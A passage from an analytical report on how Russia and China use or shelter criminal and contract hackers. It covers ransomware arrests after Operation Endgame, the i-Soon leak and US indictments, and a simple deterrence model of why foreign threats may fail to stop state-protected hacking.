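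The 2023 report covers the first six months of the full-scale war in Ukraine. The researchers monitored criminal forums, spoke to people there and compared ransomware victims from before and after the invasion. They saw gangs declare loyalty to Russia and state hackers attack Ukraine with commercially sold criminal malware. They judged it only "likely" that criminals were coordinating with the state.

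Recorded Future's 2025 report makes the strongest claims. It draws on police announcements, Russian court and media reports, forum posts and leaked chats from May 2024 to September 2025. Recorded Future states on the cover that Russian cybercrime "has shifted from tolerance to state control", and adds in the summary that leaked messages show gang leaders coordinating directly on tasks with intermediaries for Russian intelligence. The detailed evidence comes mainly from the Conti chats, in which the officials are unknown and the evidence of tasking is anecdotal. It supports the weaker conclusion that some gang leaders had useful contacts in the intelligence services.

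The reasoning is also hard to test, because almost any outcome fits it. The researchers take it as a sign of protection when the police leave a gang alone, and as a performance for foreign governments when the police arrest its members and soon release them. Both readings may be right, but comparing the people Russia arrested with those it spared provides better evidence.

### Whom Russia arrested after Operation Endgame

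In May 2024 European and US police began Operation Endgame, a campaign against the suppliers that ransomware gangs rely on. They seized the servers behind loaders, botnets and laundering services without waiting for an attack. They also named suspects and released videos intended to frighten others into giving information. A second round of major seizures followed in May 2025.

Russia also made several arrests in those months. Recorded Future is the source for most of the cases below, but it directly connects only the actions against Andreev and the laundering services to Endgame.

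| Date | Target | Action by the Russian authorities |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Fyodor Andreev, of Trickbot | Arrested him two months after Germany put him on its wanted list |
| September 2024 | "Bio", of Conti | Held him for an unknown period |
| October 2024 | Cryptex and UAPS, two laundering services | Arrested nearly 100 people and seized roubles worth $16 million |
| November 2024 | "Wazawaka", a ransomware affiliate | Arrested him |
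| January 2025 | A former investigator accused of taking bribes from hackers | Seized $10 million in bitcoin |
| March 2025 | People linked to Mamont, malware for stealing from bank accounts | Arrested them |
| April 2025 | The chief executive and co-founder of Aeza, a hosting company | Arrested them over an online drug market |

The laundering case came about a week after US and European authorities seized the services' infrastructure and the United States sanctioned their operator, Sergei Ivanov. Russian investigators could hardly have identified some 100 suspects across several regions in a week, so they had probably been watching the services for some time and acted when foreign pressure gave them more reason to. Ivanov was still in detention that December.

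Conti's leaders fared better. In May 2025 Germany announced that four more suspected members of Trickbot, including Kovalev, were on the EU's most wanted list. As of its October report, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of them. Some lower-ranking members had trouble with the police, but at least one was soon free again.

Recorded Future attributes this difference to controlled impunity, its term for protecting only useful hackers. Conti's leaders could offer intelligence, whereas a laundering service offered mainly money. Punishments can also be mild. Russian courts gave members of REvil, another ransomware gang, suspended sentences or time served.

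But the Russian government might have wanted to make several of the arrests even if no foreign police force had asked. Aeza had allegedly hosted BlackSprut, a drug market whose billboards had appeared in Moscow. Its executives were arrested even though the company had also hosted part of a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign. The laundering services did enormous business inside Russia. According to Akinina (2026), in *Осужденный экс-майор ФСБ решил вернуть изъятую недвижимость*, Russian investigators put their turnover in 2023 alone at more than 112 billion roubles.

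The laundering case later reached Dokuchaev, a former FSB officer who had been imprisoned for treason. Prosecutors say he used the laundering services. In April 2026 a court ordered his family to forfeit property worth hundreds of millions of roubles, according to CNews' *Отсидевший за госизмену бывший сотрудник Центра информационной безопасности ФСБ пожаловался на конфискацию* (2026). The seized assets included five flats, five kilograms of gold and diamonds. Kommersant's *Шпион оказался богатым* (2026) reported in September that the Moscow City Court had put the family's appeal on hold. Dokuchaev's case suggests that a direct link to the state gives a hacker little protection once he has fallen out with it.

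### Arrests and diplomacy

Russia's treatment of the gangs and the gangs' own behaviour sometimes changed at diplomatically convenient times. In 2021, after attacks on US companies including Colonial Pipeline, the United States pressed Russia to act against the gangs. Three of them, DarkSide, REvil and Avaddon, stopped extorting victims shortly before or after President Biden met President Putin that June, but ransomware attacks continued in 2022. Russia also seized criminal websites before it invaded Ukraine, which Recorded Future interprets as a show of good faith that also made it easier for Russia to deny working with criminals.

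The gangs may have read the news and decided for themselves to keep quiet, so timing alone does not show that the Kremlin gave orders. A message from the Conti chats suggests that members saw the state as divided. Around the time of the brief US-Russian cooperation in 2021, some members described the intelligence services as neutral or sympathetic to ransomware, but thought the police were on the Americans' side.

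Russia has also brought hackers home from foreign prisons. In August 2024 a multinational prisoner exchange freed Vladislav Klyushin, whose company had contracts with the Kremlin, and Roman Seleznev, the son of a member of parliament. In February 2025 the United States released Alexander Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty to laundering billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Russia had opened its own case against Vinnik while trying to block his extradition to the United States, and dropped it when he returned.

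These prisoner swaps are better evidence of the central government's involvement than the arrests are, because local police cannot negotiate a swap. They show that Moscow values some criminals enough to bargain for them, but not that it directed their crimes. Moscow may have wanted Seleznev back more because of his father than because of his hacking.

### Who decides which gangs to protect?

The three main explanations for the protection are that the Kremlin plans it, that corrupt officers sell it, and that the police neglect crimes against foreigners. Whether Moscow could stop a gang depends partly on which explanation applies.

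If Moscow protects gangs as a matter of central policy, it should be able to stop one quickly, and the gangs that survive should be the ones it finds useful. The speed of the laundering arrests and the treatment of Conti's leaders fit this explanation. Cases where one Russian agency arrests another's paying clients are harder to explain this way.

In February 2022 the police arrested six hackers who sold stolen US payment card data, and learned that they had been paying Grigory Tsaregorodtsev, an FSB officer in the city of Perm. He had discovered their business in 2016 and asked for a bribe. In April 2024 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison for taking $1.7 million. His lawyers argued that he was guilty only of fraud, since he had not provided the protection he sold.

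Sherman thinks the FSB may have chosen not to protect Tsaregorodtsev because defending an officer who had failed his clients would have damaged its reputation among other hackers. That is a guess, but the case is strong evidence of a market in protection. Officials outside the FSB sell it too. In October 2024 a court sentenced Marat Tambiev, a former investigator in Moscow, to 16 years for taking a record bribe from hackers in return for favourable decisions, according to newdosh.media's *More than a billion rubles in bitcoins are confiscated*.

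Corrupt officers and hackers have other dealings. In September 2026 a court near Moscow sentenced a police official, Anton Nesterov, to 13 years for crimes that included selling a secret FSB database to a hacker. The buyer may himself have been an FSB informant, according to a source cited in *Caught stealing* (Kanev, 2026).

If corruption explains most of the protection, the Kremlin may not know which gangs have paid whom. It could still stop a gang it singled out, because a provincial officer could not defy the Kremlin. But someone might warn the gang first, and a general order to crack down on ransomware would threaten the income of the people who had to carry it out.

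The least sinister explanation is neglect, since police in any country have more reason to pursue crimes against their own citizens. Two Russian cases from autumn 2026 fit this explanation. In October, the authorities detained suspected members of DataSuckers, a gang that had attacked businesses in both Ukraine and Russia, after a huge data theft from the Russian restaurant chain Dodo Pizza. Police reportedly traced one suspect, a 19-year-old, through an exposed internet address (Antoniuk, 2026, *Moscow police detain suspected DataSuckers hackers linked to breaches in Ukraine*). In November, Russian police broke up Vasya Grek, a group that had attacked Russian and foreign companies with fraudulent emails (Vedomosti, 2026, *Полиция задержала хакеров из группировки «Вася Грек»*).

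Neglect alone cannot easily explain why Yakubets and Kovalev remain free. Russia has had their names for years, and foreign governments have publicly accused both. If neglect were the only reason, good evidence from abroad should lead to arrests, as it has in Ukraine. Ukrainian police worked with the FBI in November 2026 to arrest four suspects from a network that included former members of Conti. The network had extorted $40.5 million from at least 28 companies, according to *Ukraine exposes ransomware network extorting US oil, healthcare firms* (Antoniuk, 2026). Neglect also doesn't fit the Perm arrests well, because the stolen cards belonged to Americans.

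Each of the three explanations is probably true of some gangs. Neglect is enough to protect an ordinary affiliate who avoids Russian victims, while a more visible criminal may need to pay an officer. A few leaders have powerful relatives or contacts in the intelligence services and have remained protected despite foreign accusations. There is little evidence that the Kremlin personally approves each arrangement, and it would not need to if officials understand which hackers they can safely arrest.

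Russia could very likely stop a particular gang if the gang's leaders lived there and a sufficiently senior official wanted them stopped. Ending ransomware altogether would be much harder, because affiliates can join another gang and anyone can reuse leaked code. If a foreign government demands action against a named group, Russia can probably deliver it, but it may arrest the group's launderers and leave its leaders free.

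## What did the i-Soon leak reveal about China's contract hackers?

China's contract hackers earn much of their money by selling break-ins and stolen data to their own government, whereas Russia's ransomware gangs live on money from their victims. In February 2024 an unknown person published the internal files of one Chinese contractor, i-Soon. SentinelLabs, in *Unmasking I-Soon* (2024), called the leak a first-of-its-kind look inside a state-linked hacking contractor.

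i-Soon, also known as Anxun, operated openly. It started in Shanghai in 2010 and has a subsidiary in Chengdu, where many hacking-for-hire companies work. Its chief executive, Wu Haibo, belonged to China's first group of hacktivists, or politically motivated hackers, according to The Record's *Leaked documents open the lid on China’s commercial hacking industry*. In 2021 the government of Sichuan province named i-Soon one of the "top 30 information security companies", as reported in Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024).

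### Are the files genuine?

The files appeared on 16 February on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a study by Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, counts more than 570 of them. They include chat messages, staff lists, product catalogues, contract records and screenshots of what looks like stolen data.

SentinelLabs at first left open whether the files were authentic, although they matched what researchers already knew about Chinese hacking. Two i-Soon employees then confirmed the leak to the Associated Press, whose story appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), and said the company and Chinese police were investigating it. Their confirmation is the best evidence that the files are real. A US grand jury later charged i-Soon employees with much the same conduct the files describe, but prosecutors may have used the leaked files, so the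 charges are not fully independent evidence.

Genuine files can still contain false claims, and i-Soon had an obvious motive to exaggerate in its sales presentations. Krebs on Security found no raw data from spying targets in the leak, only lists of how much access the hackers had gained and what kinds of data they had reached. But The Record describes a full database of hacked call records from Kyrgyzstan, and BfV lists log files from compromised telecommunications companies in Asia, so at least some of the break-ins very likely happened.

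### Clients, prices and pay

i-Soon divided its customers into four groups: public security, state security, the military and other companies. The first two probably correspond to two ministries. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and has duties in political security. The Ministry of State Security is China's civilian intelligence service, which spies abroad and hunts foreign spies at home.

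Most of the contracts were with branches of the Ministry of Public Security, and a few were with the Ministry of State Security. A military branch in Yunnan province was also a customer. Dakota Cary, a researcher at SentinelLabs, told The Record that the police were less likely to have staff who could carry out attacks, so they used contractors.

The contract titles revealed little about the work. One "Network Technology Service Contract" was for email accounts, according to a note in i-Soon's contract book. BfV thinks "Technical Cooperation Agreement" probably meant a hacking job and "Overseas Data Inquiry" meant an operation abroad.

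i-Soon also sold tools. Its catalogue listed 22 products at prices from 30,000 to 800,000 yuan (roughly €3,500 to €103,000). One generated a link that, once the victim clicked on it, opened the victim's Microsoft email account to the attacker. Another hid its user's identity and could destroy itself on command. There was even a device that looked like a power bank but sent data from the victim's network to the hackers. BfV found that untrained people could use many of the products, so a police office could buy hacking abilities without hiring hackers.

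Cary found that i-Soon appeared to have compromised at least 14 governments, as well as universities and pro-democracy organisations in Hong Kong. A list of targets included agencies in India, Vietnam, Thailand, Nigeria and Rwanda. i-Soon also pitched "counterterrorism" work to the authorities in Xinjiang and Tibet, where the government closely watches ethnic minorities. The German service found no sign of victims in Germany.

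The work paid poorly. Data from Vietnam's economy ministry seems to have brought in $55,000, and other targets were worth much less. Cary thought the low prices reflected the number of buyers and sellers and the targets' weak security. In one chat, an employee who claimed to have material from NATO's secretary general heard that the client was not very interested and replied, "what about making it cheaper? I'm running low on money".

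Other employees complained about their pay and threatened to leave. In *Behind the doors of a Chinese hacking company*, Kang and Soo describe an industry that cuts corners, has unhappy staff and is poorly secured itself. Companies often subcontracted work to each other and argued over money. Chengdu 404, a company linked to the hacking group APT41, sued i-Soon over a contract. By 2022 i-Soon was late in paying Chengdu 404 about $140,000.

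### The charges of March 2025

On 5 March 2025 the United States unsealed charges against 12 Chinese nationals. Eight had worked for i-Soon and two were officers of the Ministry of Public Security. The other two, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, allegedly belonged to a hacking group known as APT27. The hackers worked both on government orders and on their own initiative, according to *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*.

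No court has tested these claims. All ten defendants were at large when prosecutors announced the i-Soon case, and the US Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* states that they are presumed innocent. Tucker and Kang (2025) report in *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors* that China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations.

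The fullest account of i-Soon's business is in the US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries and charged them between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, plus extra for analyzing the contents. They say its revenue was tens of millions of dollars in 2021 and that its executives expected about $75 million by 2025. The alleged prices fit the leaked ones fairly well. The alleged revenue is harder to reconcile with the leaked complaints about money, but a company can have large sales and still pay its staff badly.

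Prosecutors also describe how officials gave orders. In December 2016 Wang Liyu, a police officer in Chengdu, allegedly told i-Soon to attack the website of a New York newspaper that opposed the Chinese Communist Party. i-Soon flooded the site with traffic until it went down. The following May, Wang supplied the site administrator's username and password. In September 2017 Sheng Jing, an officer in Shenzhen, asked which internet addresses inside China had visited the site, so that the police could look for dissidents. i-Soon sold the ministry a spreadsheet of the addresses.

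Some of the alleged attacks failed. In October 2017 i-Soon sent fake emails to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, hoping staff would type their passwords into a copy of the agency's sign-in page, but it got nothing. The company's own rules for such emails began with a ban on mass mailings, written three times, because defenders spot repeated messages more easily.

### Hacking first and finding a buyer later

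i-Soon did not always wait for an order. In speculative hacking, a company breaks in first and looks for a government buyer afterwards. The leaked files support this part of the prosecutors' account. Staff looked for databases that they thought police officers would buy, such as Vietnamese traffic records, and the contract books include a category for buying data.

The indictment alleges that in July 2022 i-Soon employees stole emails from the New York State Assembly, then offered them to several offices of the Ministry of State Security. To attract interest, they allegedly showed officers a message that members of a religious organisation banned in China had sent to an Assembly representative.

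In another case, i-Soon broke into the email server of a large American religious organisation on its own initiative and offered both ministries access. At least one was interested and gave i-Soon further directions. On Healey's spectrum of state responsibility, the first break-in would come close to "state-encouraged" and the later work to "state-ordered".

i-Soon could also sell the same material twice. In 2017 it allegedly took emails from a Hong Kong newspaper executive on police orders and later gave data from the same account to the Ministry of State Security.

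Sellers did not need to do the hacking themselves. Chen Cheng, i-Soon's chief operating officer, allegedly sold the Ministry of State Security access to inboxes at Taiwan's foreign ministry that a close associate of the company had obtained. In late 2022, after leaving i-Soon, Chen tried to sell access to South Korean foreign ministry accounts. Chen had samples from the associate, who never regained access to the accounts.

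Speculative hacking weakens the argument that fear of retaliation will stop governments from stealing AI models. A foreign threat might persuade an official not to order a theft, but a company hacking speculatively steals without an order, before any official has to decide whether to buy. Governments can still discourage such thefts by making clear that they will not buy what is stolen, but only if the company has no other buyers.

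### Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai

Yin and Zhou allegedly sold both stolen data and access to the networks they had broken into. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* covers June 2018 to November 2020 and lists seven American victims, including a defence contractor, a law firm, a county government and a group of hospitals. Prosecutors say Yin hacked to raise money for personal purchases, while Zhou discussed prices, looked for customers and talked about recruiting other groups so that clients could pay for a large-scale attack.

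The hackers' costs were tiny. The money laundering charge concerns about $466 in bitcoin payments for rented servers, made on 12 days in 2019. The victims spent millions of dollars repairing the damage.

Prosecutors accuse the two of acting for private gain, but their buyers were not necessarily ordinary criminals. The indictment describes the buyers only in terms such as "interested clients". *Joint Investigation Leads to Indictments of Chinese Nationals for Computer Hacking Campaign* (2025), from the US Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS), says they had ties to the Chinese government.

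When the US Treasury sanctioned Zhou and his company, Shanghai Heiying, it said that in 2020 he seemed to be working from a list of wanted information that included border crossings, telecommunications data and details of public servants. In *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker*, the department judged that the list "almost certainly" came from Chinese intelligence. If so, Yin and Zhou were freelancers supplying the same market as i-Soon. The Treasury also says Yin took part in the 2024 break-in at the department itself.

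### Crime on the side

APT41 offers clearer evidence of hackers who spied and also stole for themselves. In September 2020 the US Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese nationals it linked to the group, three of them from Chengdu 404. Prosecutors alleged that APT41 had broken into foreign government networks and targeted democracy activists in Hong Kong. They also accused members of using ransomware, secretly mining cryptocurrency on victims' computers and stealing virtual goods from video game companies to resell.

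Jiang Lizhi, a Chengdu 404 defendant, allegedly boasted to a colleague that he was close to the Ministry of State Security and that it would protect him "unless something very big happens". The protection he described resembles the Russian bargain, but his boast is weak evidence of what the ministry had agreed to.

The charges did not damage the company's standing with i-Soon. The Record reported that i-Soon executives, in a leaked chat about the charges, joked about making the accused drink 41 shots of liquor the next time they met.

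APT41 later turned to fraud as well. In 2022 the US Secret Service said the group had stolen at least $20 million in American COVID relief money. Outsiders do not know whether any Chinese official approved the thefts, which brought in cash rather than intelligence.

More recently, researchers have found Chinese espionage tools in ransomware attacks. The security company Symantec reported in February 2025 that an attacker had used RA World ransomware against a software company in Asia and demanded $2 million. The attacker also used a set of tools that Symantec had seen only in spying operations. Symantec's best guess was that one person was using an employer's tools to make money on the side.

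Spies can also use ransomware to destroy evidence and make an operation look like ordinary crime. Recorded Future and another security company suggested this in 2024 as one explanation for attacks on an Indian hospital and Brazil's presidency, which they linked to a suspected Chinese espionage group called ChamelGang. So shared tools alone don't prove that a hacker was moonlighting. In the Symantec case, private profit is the better explanation because the attacker made a serious attempt to collect a ransom.

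### QTFY and its hidden network

On 26 August 2026 the United States seized the internet domains behind two Chinese hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms Operated and Used by China State-Sponsored* (2026), a group called QTFY, whose members worked for the company Nanjing Xinjiuwei, built and ran both platforms. QTFY's alleged victims include NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Department of Energy, the US Senate and the Justice Department.

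QScan searched the internet for poorly protected devices, such as home routers and security cameras, and infected them automatically. QTRouter then passed the hackers' traffic through those devices, so that an attack from China seemed to come from another country or even from the victim's own area. The FBI says that QTFY exploited devices in more than 130 countries. A service like this makes attacks harder to attribute, which weakens threats of punishment.

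Investigators say in an affidavit that the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military were the main users, as Greig (2026) reports in *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*. The FBI began investigating in 2018. One of its first cases was a 2019 attack on NASA, which it traced to locations and email addresses in China. The latest was an attack on the Senate in 2026. A court relied on the sworn affidavit to authorise the seizures, but Nanjing Xinjiuwei has not had to answer it at trial.

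The FBI also says that QTFY had customers outside the Chinese government, but doesn't name them. They could be criminals, but they could equally be other contractors, since many of i-Soon's corporate customers were companies much like itself. Until the FBI says more, the QTFY case is good evidence that contractors sell to several kinds of client, but only weak evidence that they equip criminals.

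### How far do officials control these companies?

Officials closely controlled some operations. If the US charges are accurate, police officers picked targets, handed over passwords and received the stolen data. i-Soon also trained police to hack without its help. The leaked chats show that the Ministry of Public Security gave companies access to demonstrations of how to exploit software flaws that were not yet public.

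In other cases, officials seem to have learned of a break-in only when someone tried to sell them the results. Prosecutors say the bureaus sometimes operated independently of one another, so even a well-informed officer in Chengdu might not have known what i-Soon was doing for Shanghai. Subcontracting made oversight harder still, as did staff who left and kept hacking on their own. Liang Guodong, for example, had already left i-Soon when he allegedly tried to get into about 63 email accounts at the US Commerce Department in May 2018.

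Cost helps to explain why the government accepts this. Kang and Soo report that Chinese agencies use contractors to save money and extend their reach, but that the rules are often murky and poorly enforced. Tighter supervision would cost more and might discourage companies from bringing in data that nobody had asked for. Loose control also makes it easier for the government to deny involvement, and US prosecutors think the ministries used contractors partly to hide their role.

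The government nevertheless has great power over the companies when it chooses to use it. They are within reach of Chinese police, and i-Soon depended mainly on state customers. Officials could ruin such a company by cancelling its contracts, but Moscow can't put that kind of pressure on a gang that lives on foreign ransoms. Chinese officials could probably stop a company from repeating an attack that caused trouble, but they may not be able to prevent the first one. Withholding work would also be less effective against hackers with a profitable sideline.

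### How typical is i-Soon?

The i-Soon files gave outsiders their first look inside a Chinese hacking contractor, so they strongly shape how people picture the rest of the industry. US charges, sanctions and seizures show that many other companies do similar work.

| Company | Alleged activity | US action |
|---|---|---|
| Chengdu 404 | Hacking as part of APT41 | Charged three executives, 2020 |
| Sichuan Silence | Breaking into firewalls | Sanctioned it, December 2024 |
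| Integrity Technology Group | A role in the Flax Typhoon hacking campaign | Sanctioned it, January 2025 |
| Sichuan Juxinhe | A role in Salt Typhoon, a group that broke into US telecommunications companies | Sanctioned it, January 2025 |
| i-Soon | Hacking for at least 43 government bureaus | Unsealed charges against eight employees, March 2025 |
| Shanghai Heiying | Employing Yin and other hackers | Sanctioned it, March 2025 |
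| Nanjing Xinjiuwei | Running QTFY's platforms | Seized the platforms' domains, August 2026 |

This list of companies probably omits careful ones and those that concentrate on Asia, because the United States acts mainly against companies that attack Americans and that its investigators manage to identify. Even so, the list supports BfV's conclusion that cyberespionage in China has become an industry, in which competition pushes companies to improve their tools and keep prices low.

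i-Soon may be less typical in skill. Analysts told the Associated Press that the leak revealed no especially novel or powerful tools. Most of its contracts came from the police, whose requests often concerned dissidents and minorities, and its attempt on the Defense Intelligence Agency failed. Salt Typhoon and QTFY reached much harder targets. i-Soon is therefore a better guide to how the market works than to what the strongest contractors can do. A company of its standard would probably struggle to steal a well-guarded AI model, but the Chinese government can also hire companies that have helped to break into telecommunications networks and US federal agencies.

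## Why might threats fail to deter a state that uses or shelters criminal hackers?

Foreign police can rarely reach hackers in North Korea, Russia or China, so foreign governments pressure the state that protects them instead. Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) defines deterrence as making someone believe that an act will harm them more than they can expect to benefit. A protecting state may have good reasons to doubt that using or sheltering hackers will do so.

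### A simple calculation

A government has reason to continue using or sheltering criminal hackers while

B > A × P × C

- B is the benefit it gets from the hacking, after its own expenses.
- A is the chance of attribution, meaning that another government traces the hacking to the protecting state firmly enough and soon enough to act.
- P is the chance that the other government then punishes it.
- C is the added cost of the punishment, meaning the harm beyond what the protecting state would suffer anyway.

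Multiplying A, P and C gives the expected cost of continuing. All four terms are the protecting state's own estimates, so a threat it doesn't notice or believe has no effect.

The table applies the formula to the three arrangements. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Arrangement | Benefit | Chance of attribution | Chance of punishment | Added cost | Expected cost | Weakest term |
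|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-run | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 100 | 81 | Added cost |
| Tolerated | 50 | 50% | 20% | 200 | 20 | Chance of punishment |
| Contracted | 100 | 10% | 50% | 800 | 40 | Chance of attribution |

In the state-run case, other governments almost always identify the thief and respond, but they have little left to take away from the state. Even if attribution and punishment were certain, the expected penalty would rise only to 100, a tenth of the benefit. The penalty imposed would have to exceed about 1,235 before the state had reason to stop.

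A state gains least from criminal hackers when it only tolerates them, because the gangs keep the ransoms. Other governments can often show where a gang operates, but they seldom punish a state for failing to arrest someone. If the chance of punishment rose from 20% to more than 50%, the expected harm from punishment would exceed the state's benefit from tolerating the gangs. However, officers who take bribes from hackers may resist a change that would suit the government as a whole, to protect their own gains.

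In the contracted case, the state has a great deal to lose but doesn't expect anyone to prove its role in time. A chance of attribution above 25% would be enough to deter it. Timing matters because an official who expects to have changed jobs before any charges are announced may treat the risk as close to zero. US prosecutors accused police officers of directing i-Soon, but they announced the charges in 2025, more than eight years after the first attack they described.

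Outsiders can also misjudge how much a state benefits from hacking. Moscow, Beijing and Tehran think in terms of "information security", which includes control over what people say and read, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). Chinese police who buy a list of dissidents' internet addresses may value it far more than its price suggests. A threat that looks large compared with the contract could therefore still be too small to outweigh the political benefit.

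### Why added cost matters more than total cost

Suppose foreign governments can do 1,000 points of economic harm to a country and have already done 900. Further sanctions can add at most 100. If the existing sanctions will stay in place whether or not the country's government stops hacking, they give it no reason to stop.

North Korea is close to this position. UN sanctions on it mainly concern nuclear weapons and missiles, so giving up cryptocurrency theft would not end them. Sanctions can even increase the benefit of stealing, since they were one of the pressures that pushed North Korea towards cryptocurrency. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director whom Nye quotes, worried less about China doing catastrophic damage than about weaker, renegade states that "have nothing to lose".

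An offer to lift sanctions can restore some of the missing pressure. Glenn Snyder, an early theorist of deterrence, included promises of reward in deterrence alongside threats. If other governments credibly offered to remove 500 points of existing sanctions, continuing to hack would mean forgoing that relief. But the hackers' government would have to trust the offer, and the other governments would have to accept rewarding a state for ending its thefts. They would also lose pressure they want for other purposes, such as limiting North Korea's nuclear programme.

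Punishment can also weaken later threats, because deterrence works better while the other side still has something worth protecting. A government that has already cut off nearly all trade with a state has little trade left to threaten. Nye gives a more dangerous example from 1941, when a US embargo on exports to Japan contributed to the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japanese leaders feared that their country would be strangled if they did not take a risk.

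### Why the threatening state may hold back

A threat may also fail because carrying it out could hurt the government that made it. Suppose that punishing Russia for a ransomware attack would prevent 20 points of future harm to the United States but provoke retaliation that did 30 points of harm. The United States would have reason to hold back, and if Russia knew this, it would take the threat less seriously. A government might still punish an attack to protect its reputation for keeping its word, but it would suffer too much retaliation if it did so every time.

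Retaliation is a serious concern for countries that depend heavily on computer networks. In *Cyber War*, which Nye cites, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake argued that this dependence should deter the United States from starting large-scale cyber warfare. Companies may also oppose punishing the state responsible, since some fear reprisals against their business and decide that losing a few trade secrets is cheaper.

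Another danger is blaming the wrong party. After hackers stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia. US prosecutors later identified the culprits as a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. If the United States had acted on the first suspicions, it would have punished Russia for a crime the gang committed. A country could even stage an attack to start a quarrel between two others.

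Governments can reduce uncertainty by announcing exactly which attacks will bring which response. But Nye warns that being too precise encourages opponents to keep their attacks just below the threshold for a stronger response. The hackers' small, frequent crimes suit this tactic because no single one justifies a dangerous response.

### What deniability does

Deniability means a government can plausibly claim it was not responsible for an operation. *Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020) lists it among the reasons states have long used proxies, along with escaping international law and fighting when the public does not want war. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026), the full Chatham House study, finds that the variety of Russian proxies gives Moscow "calibrated deniability" and makes sanctions easier to evade.

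A denial can be useful even if foreign intelligence services don't believe it. Nye distinguishes three audiences for attribution. The victim's government can rely on secret sources. The attacking government knows what it did but not how much the other side can prove. The public at home and abroad may need to be persuaded that retaliation is fair, and denials help most with this audience. Deniability therefore often lowers the chance of punishment more than the chance of attribution.

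Persuading the public that a state was behind an attack can expose intelligence sources. After North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the US government at first withheld some of its evidence, and many technical experts doubted the accusation. Doubts eased after the press reported that the United States had access to North Korean networks, but the report exposed a valuable source of intelligence. A government may prefer to stay quiet rather than lose such a source.

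Criminals provide good cover because investigators often treat skill as a sign of state involvement. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, points out that this approach misses attacks in which a state has helped outsiders or handed them the job. It can also lead investigators to blame a state wrongly, since capable criminals can act alone. But the attacking government can never be sure that its deception has worked, and that doubt may discourage it from ordering a very serious attack.

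### States that will not stop their hackers and states that cannot

So far the calculation has treated each state as a single decision-maker. Principal-agent theory, which comes from economics, deals with what happens when one party, the principal, gives work to another, the agent. Three conditions make delegation difficult:

- Hidden action: the principal can't see everything that the agent does.
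- Divergent aims: the agent wants something different from the principal.
- Costly supervision: watching the agent takes money, time and skilled people.

An intelligence service with its own hackers can give orders and discipline staff, but it still has to trust people whose work is hard to follow. A company like i-Soon can hide side jobs from officials and wants to sell the same data to several buyers. A ransomware gang chooses its own work, so it is strictly the state's agent only when an officer asks for a favour, and even then it mainly wants to get paid and stay out of prison.

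A threat may fail if supervising the hackers would burden the government more than the punishment would. In the invented case of contracted hackers, the government's expected loss from foreign punishment is 40 points. If closer supervision would mean losing 60 points, the government will leave its contractors alone even if it dislikes some of their attacks. A stronger threat could persuade it to supervise them more closely. But if no supervision could reveal what the hackers were doing, a stronger threat would lead to punishment without improving their behaviour.

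Poor control can also harm the protecting state. Borghard and Lonergan, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Can States Calculate the Risks of Using Cyber Proxies?* (2016), describe two dilemmas. In the "Promethean dilemma", a government gives hackers tools that they could later turn against it. In the other, inadvertent escalation, hackers with a more extreme agenda than their sponsor's exceed their instructions and cause a crisis. These risks reduce the benefit of using proxies even if no foreign government makes a threat.

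Egloff's *Semi-State Actors in Cybersecurity* gives another reason to doubt that a neat chain of command links the state to the hackers. He defines semi-state actors as groups that have a close relationship with one state and sometimes advance its interests without being part of it. These groups cooperate and compete with the state at the same time. The Russian officer who takes a gang's money and the police who later arrest the gang fit this description well.

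*Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering* (Egloff, 2017) compares modern states' use or toleration of hackers and criminal organisations to privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack other countries' trade. The analogy suits these cases better than one with the Cold War, because navies, trading companies, privateers and pirates all operated at sea together. It fits ransomware gangs less well, because they have no public licence that a government could withdraw.

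Governments that tolerate criminal hackers pose a problem familiar from terrorism. *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (Byman, 2005) defines passive support as knowingly letting a group raise money, recruit or enjoy sanctuary without directly helping it. The definition excludes governments that try to stop a group and fail, don't know about it, or are too weak to act, but it includes those that deliberately avoid building the capacity to act. A government can do this by underfunding its police or never passing the necessary laws.

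Threats may achieve nothing against a state that lacks the capacity to stop its hackers, but training, equipment and shared intelligence can help it. If a state is unwilling to stop them, this help could be useless or harmful, and the state has to face worse consequences for not acting. A state's response when it has its own reasons to act can help show which problem it has. Russia quickly detained suspected DataSuckers members after the theft from Dodo Pizza, which suggests that it often has the means to stop gangs that attack foreigners but lacks the will.

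Chinese officials may not know beforehand when hackers break into a system hoping to sell what they steal, but their ignorance is partly a choice, because they are willing to buy stolen data they did not order. North Korea directs its own thieves, and there is little reason to think it has lost control of them.

Pressure can make an unwilling state less cooperative. Byman thought military strikes on passive sponsors would usually backfire, and economic penalties should start as symbolic measures to embarrass the state. In his later book *Deadly Connections* (2005), he warns that every tool for influencing a state sponsor can strengthen its bond with the group it sponsors. For example, threatening Russia over a gang might let the gang's protectors present an arrest as surrender to foreigners.

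Byman's cases also offer some hope. Passive support declined over time in all four countries he studied, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Greece and the United States, although it did not end everywhere. Embarrassment was surprisingly effective in Saudi Arabia. But many passive sponsors were friendly with the country pressuring them and had alliances to protect, while Russia has much less of that kind of relationship to lose.

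### The hackers' own calculation

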